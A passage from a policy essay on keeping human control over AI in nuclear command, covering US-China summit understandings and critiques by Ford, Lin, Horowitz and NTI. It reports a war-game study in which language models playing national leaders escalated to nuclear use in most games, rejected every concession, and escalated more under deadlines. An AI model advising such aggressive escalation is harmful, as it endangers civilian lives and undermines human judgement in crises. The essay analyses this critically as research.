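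Most of the movement since then has been between Washington and Beijing. China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in May, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* came out soon afterwards. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. Chatham House had suggested in May that the two countries prepare to communicate during an emergency caused by AI, and the channel could help with that if it includes their militaries.

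Researchers were pressing for more. The same month, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposed steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) called for a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control from the major nuclear powers and urged Trump and Xi to start talks on AI in nuclear systems at the September summit.

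On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A nuclear strike would be a major military operation, so the understanding should cover it, along with many conventional attacks that the Lima statement left out. But "involved" is an even looser word than "control", and Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. This is also an American official's description of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

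Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps for managing nuclear risks, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control. If that omission was deliberate, the new dialogue could be the best chance yet to bring Russia into a shared promise, although it would not include Britain and France. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

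No public record shows Rose taking part in these efforts. He was at the NNSA when the Pentagon published its review and the State Department issued its declaration, but his agency produced neither. He left in April 2024, before Dean's appeal, the Geneva talks and the Lima statement. Jill Hruby, the head of the NNSA, proposed confidence-building measures in 2023, but these concerned nuclear testing. The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen does match the format Rose recommended in 2025, and the promises made so far are all non-binding, as he prefers.

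## Objections to the promise, and how far Rose's position answers them

The main objections to a promise of human control come from writers who do not mention Rose. One of them doubts that any agreement on military software can work. Rose has never defended the promise in his own words, so any answer has to come from his writing on arms control in general.

### An easy promise

Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of under secretary of state for arms control in 2020, calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), arguing that a decision to start a nuclear war is the last thing a leader would hand to a computer.

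The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the same case with more evidence. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because an army is unlikely to advertise work on nuclear command. The commentary argues for limiting hypersonic missiles instead, because they steer around sensors, leaving leaders less time to decide.

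The best reply comes from Ford's own essay, which names the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system as a counterexample. Ford says it was apparently meant to launch the remaining Soviet arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that in most versions Perimeter would have passed launch authority to local commanders, which leaves people involved, and that whether Moscow ever fully deployed it is disputed.

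Ford also sees "some logic" in fully autonomous nuclear strikes once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible. He concedes that this would break with the Biden–Xi statement. Ford used to head US arms control policy, so his view suggests that the promise rules out something a government might want to do.

The temptation is probably greater elsewhere. Horowitz expects it to be strongest in countries that doubt their forces would survive a first strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. He also thinks autocrats who distrust their soldiers may want fewer people between themselves and the weapons. AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that autocrats will never give up control. Both could be right, because a dictator could keep the decision for himself and automate the work of officers who might refuse to carry it out. The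 American promise would rule this out, but the Biden–Xi statement would allow it because it covers only the decision.

Rose's framework partly answers the charge that the promise is symbolic. His proposed limit on heavy multiple-warhead missiles, like a limit on hypersonic missiles, is meant to relieve the pressure to decide quickly. But the talks he proposes would include only the United States, Russia and China, not the smaller nuclear powers that worry Horowitz.

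### Deciding on filtered information

A more serious objection is that a president can make the decision personally and still not control it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is technically still in the loop, but all of the leader's information about the attack comes from the software.

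Shanahan also worries about AI outside the nuclear command system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might end up in an assessment that reaches the president. The people handling that assessment might not know that a machine wrote part of it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

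The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, heard similar concerns when it interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report the experts' answers, which do not amount to a consensus, in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The study grew out of a concern among NTI's advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". One interviewee pointed out that language models can instantly produce detailed, polished briefing papers, and a president may take the polish as a sign that the staff have already thought hard about the contents. This is a good point, because until recently a careful-looking document was decent evidence that a person had taken care over it.

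Ford sees a greater danger in conventional war between nuclear powers. Software that picks targets for military efficiency might choose a command centre that also controls nuclear forces, and the other side could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. A promise about nuclear decisions would not cover such a strike, because it would be conventional. Ford cites press reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon system for identifying targets, lets one operator approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30. That is 45 seconds per target, which leaves little time to check whether a building has other uses. Ford says he cannot judge such reports from outside.

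The best reply is that leaders have always depended on information filtered by other people and machines. The American promise can at least require somebody to check the information against an independent source, if the Pentagon counts that step as "critical".

Training may also help. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. His own research with Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to be overconfident in it, so more experience should reduce the problem.

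Rose remarks that AI shapes the context of nuclear decisions, which is close to Shanahan's point, but he proposes no rules for a country's own software.

### How much one alarm should count

A worked example shows why the independent source matters so much. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that one alert period in 100,000 contains a real attack. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. Over 100,000 periods, it will raise about one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

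0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

The system is right 99.9% of the time, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because quiet periods far outnumber attacks. If engineers cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 9%.

Even with the improved system, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. A president with minutes to decide would need to know this, because hearing that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily lead them to take an alarm as near proof of one. An alarm justifies looking for more evidence, but it comes nowhere near justifying a launch.

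A second sensor helps far more than better software. If it has the same error rates as the original system and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 91%. But this works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Lin thinks an AI that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates every sensor at once. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to see that the warning was false.

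The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, one period in 1,000 might contain an attack, and about half of the original system's alarms would then be real. Radar data cannot show how likely an attack was beforehand, so people have to judge that from the political situation. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a computer warning of an American missile attack to his superiors as a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future Petrov might trust the machine more than his own judgment.

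### Language models in a simulated crisis

A president who had to weigh such an alarm might want advice from a language model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models behave in a nuclear crisis, although they played national leaders rather than advisers. At King's College London, he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once.

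The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's current choice. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, and disclosed the change only to that model.

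At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached strategic nuclear threats. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice raised GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The 95% figure is a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis. Payne's rules generally gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, and a big enough lead in territory won the game, so escalating was often a good way to win. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all of his findings with statistical confidence, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The study also had no human players, so it did not compare models with people, although AI Frontiers accepts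 as accurate a New York Post headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a president facing incoming missiles always has a deadline, and someone who had tested this model only in games without one would have thought it cautious.

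AI Frontiers objects that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But a leader can reject a model's recommendation and still be influenced by its prediction of how the enemy will react.

### Limits that nobody can inspect

Lin argues that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to watch the other build silos and submarines, but satellites cannot show what a computer is doing. Inspectors on site would have to examine the code actually running, and a country determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that countries should not rely on such agreements to protect their nuclear forces.

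His argument works best against limits on software that helps one country attack another, such as AI that tracks submarines. A country that secretly kept such a tool would gain an advantage over rivals that gave theirs up. But a country that breaks a promise of human control takes on much of the risk itself. If a Russian program launched missiles on a false alarm, American retaliation would fall on Russia. Most governments therefore have a good reason to keep the promise even if nobody can check.

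This reply has two weaknesses. First, a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders may think secret automation is worth the risk. Second, a promise that nobody can verify does little to correct a false belief that a rival has reduced human oversight, and Shanahan warns that such a belief could itself be destabilising.

Lin's alternative is for each country to limit its own uses of AI. He considers a use less risky if it meets one or more of these conditions:

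- mistakes would have small consequences
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- the output has a clear right answer to compare it with
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails
- there is a way to stop the worst results of a failure

Software that predicts when missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, but software that decides whether an attack is under way fails at least the first four. The stakes are enormous, there is no commercial equivalent, officers have only minutes, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

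Horowitz is more hopeful about diplomacy. He suggests an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. Countries would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, so a malfunction would be less likely to look like an attack. This could limit the damage from an accident, though it would not prove that anyone had kept a promise.

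The crisis communication Rose wants answers part of Lin's objection, since a hotline is useful even if nobody can inspect the software. But Rose does not explain how Washington could tell whether Beijing was keeping a promise about its computers.

### What strict limits could give up

Some proposals go well beyond a promise about human control. Horowitz notes that an international commission on military AI has called for legally binding limits on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Strict limits could deprive governments of useful software. Software that recognizes a launch faster could give a leader more time to think, and the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed often mentioned more reliable warning as a benefit of new technology.

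Ford argues that AI could help with planning. A president under attack has a limited menu of prepared options, and planners can do little to change them within a few minutes. AI could work out an alternative that spares certain targets and estimate how many civilians that strike would kill. Ford rightly compares this with the help a president would get today, not with days of work by expert advisers. But the president would have no time to check the estimate, and a wrong one could make a strike seem more acceptable than it is.

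Trusting AI too little is also risky. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then underrate it after disappointments even as it improves, and finally judge it about right. During the period of underrating, officers might ignore a program that could have exposed a false warning. He compares them to Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept their soldiers using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. The comparison has limits, because a general could learn from a lost battle but nobody gets a second chance after a mistaken nuclear launch. Horowitz concedes that slightly too much distrust could be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

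To reduce errors, Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote on whether a warning is real. This has the same problem as the second sensor. Developers would have to train all the models on simulated attacks, and if the simulations share a mistake, the models may all make it.

A promise of human control allows all of these uses as long as a person takes each critical step, so this objection applies to broad bans but not to the American text. Rose also prefers to leave many uses unsettled, which allows for better warning software.

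Rose has a harder time answering Horowitz's main argument, which is that countries confident they could retaliate after a first strike have little reason to use AI dangerously, while less secure countries may refuse even an agreement on human control. China's willingness to keep people in charge may therefore depend on whether its leaders think enough of their missiles would survive an American attack. Golden Dome and Rose's proposed build-up could both make them less sure of this. His offer to trade away space-based interceptors would tend to reassure them, so it may be more relevant to AI than anything he has written about AI.

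### Beyond a promise

Writers who consider the promise insufficient want governments to show that their systems are safe. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are periodic, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems that look for ways to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Past reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but NTI warns that AI may undermine both assumptions.

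A government can start such a review without negotiating with anyone, and its reviewers can examine classified equipment. They can also look for AI in the intelligence and conventional systems that worry Shanahan. But rivals learn little from a secret review, so it may make a country safer without reassuring anyone else.

Governments could also agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental launch, much as regulators set safety targets for nuclear power stations. Such a limit would have the advantage of covering every cause of an accident. A tired officer's mistake and a faulty program would both count toward it, so a government could not meet it just by involving a person in the launch decision.

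It would be hard to measure whether a system met such a ceiling. If the ceiling were one chance in a million per year, a country would need about three million years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a system met it. Engineers would instead have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Estimating those rates is feasible for a valve, but much less so for a machine-learning program that meets a situation unlike anything in its training, or for a frightened official. A ceiling might be a useful discipline within a fail-safe review, but as an international commitment it would mostly produce arguments about the calculation.

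Tests of human control look more practical. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Testers could feed a warning centre a convincing false alarm and measure how often and how quickly officers catch it. They could also switch the AI off during an exercise to see whether the crew can still do the job, or ask the official playing the president which parts of a briefing came from software. All of these tests should run against a realistic clock, since both people and models may behave differently under a deadline.

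Shanahan cautions that exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. Still, failing an exercise would show a command centre a problem that no promise would have revealed. Governments could also exchange test methods without revealing their results or code, which would address part of Lin's objection.

Rose has not publicly proposed any of these measures. The closest he has come is his 2023 speech on software assurance, in which he described NNSA exercises in finding hidden malware. A warning centre could run a similar exercise by hiding a false attack in its sensor data.
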